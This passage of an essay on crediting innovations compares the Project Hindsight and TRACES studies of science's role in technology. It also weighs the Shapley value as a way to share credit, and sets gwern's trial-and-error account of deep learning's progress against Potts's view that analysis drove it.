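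Their factors, software and hardware, can be varied. They describe an experiment on programs that solve logic puzzles, in which researchers ran 2019 programs on computers from about 1999 and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so the Shapley value gives software and hardware about equal credit. However, no one can repeat 2017 with the same engineers and ablations but without the earlier diagnosis of the fixed-length list, so for understanding and search the formula needs values of v that nobody can measure.

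### Two earlier counts with opposite answers

In the 1960s two arms of the US government tried to measure how much science had contributed to new technology. The Department of Defense studied 20 weapons and other military systems to find which recent advances made them better than their predecessors. Its final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), counts 710 "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. The investigators classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only two events (0.3%) came from undirected science, meaning research outside any larger practical programme.

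The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a study called TRACES that came to the opposite conclusion. Its researchers traced the histories of civilian innovations such as the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder and the electron microscope. They classed about 70% of the events behind these innovations as non-mission research, meaning research done to gain knowledge without a particular application in mind.

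Hindsight went back mostly to 1945, and to 1935 for some of the science, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's summary in *Science*, reports that only 10% of the innovations existed when engineers designed the earlier systems. That follows fairly directly from the method, which excluded anything both generations of a weapon had in common. Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations therefore got no credit, just as the LSTM gets none in a total that starts from it.

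The figures in TRACES allow a rough check of how much the window matters. About 70% of its non-mission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of its mission-oriented events. Out of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and a 20-year window would keep 21 of those and between 19 and 30 of the others. The non-mission share would then fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%, which is a large drop but still leaves it far above 9% or 0.3%.

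So other choices must explain much of the gap. Weapons and contraceptive pills may depend on science to different degrees. The categories also differed, so someone who developed a new material could count as a technologist in Hindsight and a non-mission researcher in TRACES. Each TRACES team classified its own events, without rules as detailed as Hindsight's.

Each study's results suited its sponsor. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit an objective analysis. The criticism of TRACES has some merit, but Hindsight was less objective than Lane suggests. Its investigators spent about three months on each system, and their estimated coverage of the relevant events ranged from 20% for a transport aircraft to over 95% for two naval mines.

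Hindsight also gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted as much as a better way to weld aluminium. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defended this by arguing that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors were still large and leaky and the power came from lead batteries, so every advance was equally necessary. For the same reason, the Shapley value gives equal credit to factors that are useless alone. This argument is much less convincing for neural networks, where SwiGLU works without rotary encoding and the measured gains range from 1.09× to 352×.

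The Defense investigators had also planned to calculate the return on research spending, but they never found a satisfactory way. One obstacle was that improvements in a weapon came from many advances acting together, so the investigators could not divide the added value among the advances. They also warned against using their result to argue against basic science, and doubted that anyone who didn't know wave mechanics could have invented the transistor.

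### Could researchers have reasoned their way there?

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous essayist gwern makes a strong argument for trial and error. Neural networks might have produced impressive results years earlier on existing supercomputers, but only with the right techniques. Finding those took a long series of failed prototypes, which nobody would pay to run on a supercomputer. The field had to wait until a single graphics card was enough, and then the successes came quickly.

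On this account, researchers always had plenty of ideas but lacked a way to tell the good ones from the bad. According to gwern, they already had residual networks in the 1980s, but these made no difference until others reinvented them in 2015. Having backpropagation earlier would not have helped much either, because there were no large networks to train with it. In gwern's view, people are not clever enough to find all the necessary techniques without many failures, or to show in advance that an idea would work. A related annual review, *2019 News*, argues that large numbers of simple units, trained for long enough on varied tasks, can reach general intelligence without much hand-engineering.

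Potts, who credits analysis with every major innovation, takes nearly the opposite view. The writer Michael Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says some problems in lattice field theory are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become solvable once researchers build the right symmetries into the network. DeepMind's Danilo Rezende agreed. These examples are evidence against the idea that generic methods always work best, but they rely on knowledge of physics rather than of how networks learn, so they support Potts only indirectly.

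gwern and Potts are partly answering different questions. Potts is interested in where proposals came from, as in the "stated motive" and "singled out" rules. gwern is interested in what held the field back, which is closer to the delay rule. A derivation can be the true source of a design and still bring forward its success by very little, if the design has to wait 20 years for enough compute.

The evidence on small changes to the transformer supports gwern's view, since most modifications that had plausible reasons behind them failed when Narang and colleagues tested them. The LSTM is the best counterexample. Hochreiter's derivation ruled out the obvious remedies when compute was very scarce, which removed the need for the kind of trial and error that gwern considers unavoidable. The history of residual networks shows that an idea can go unused for decades, but it doesn't show whether the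 people who eventually made it work did so by reasoning or by luck.
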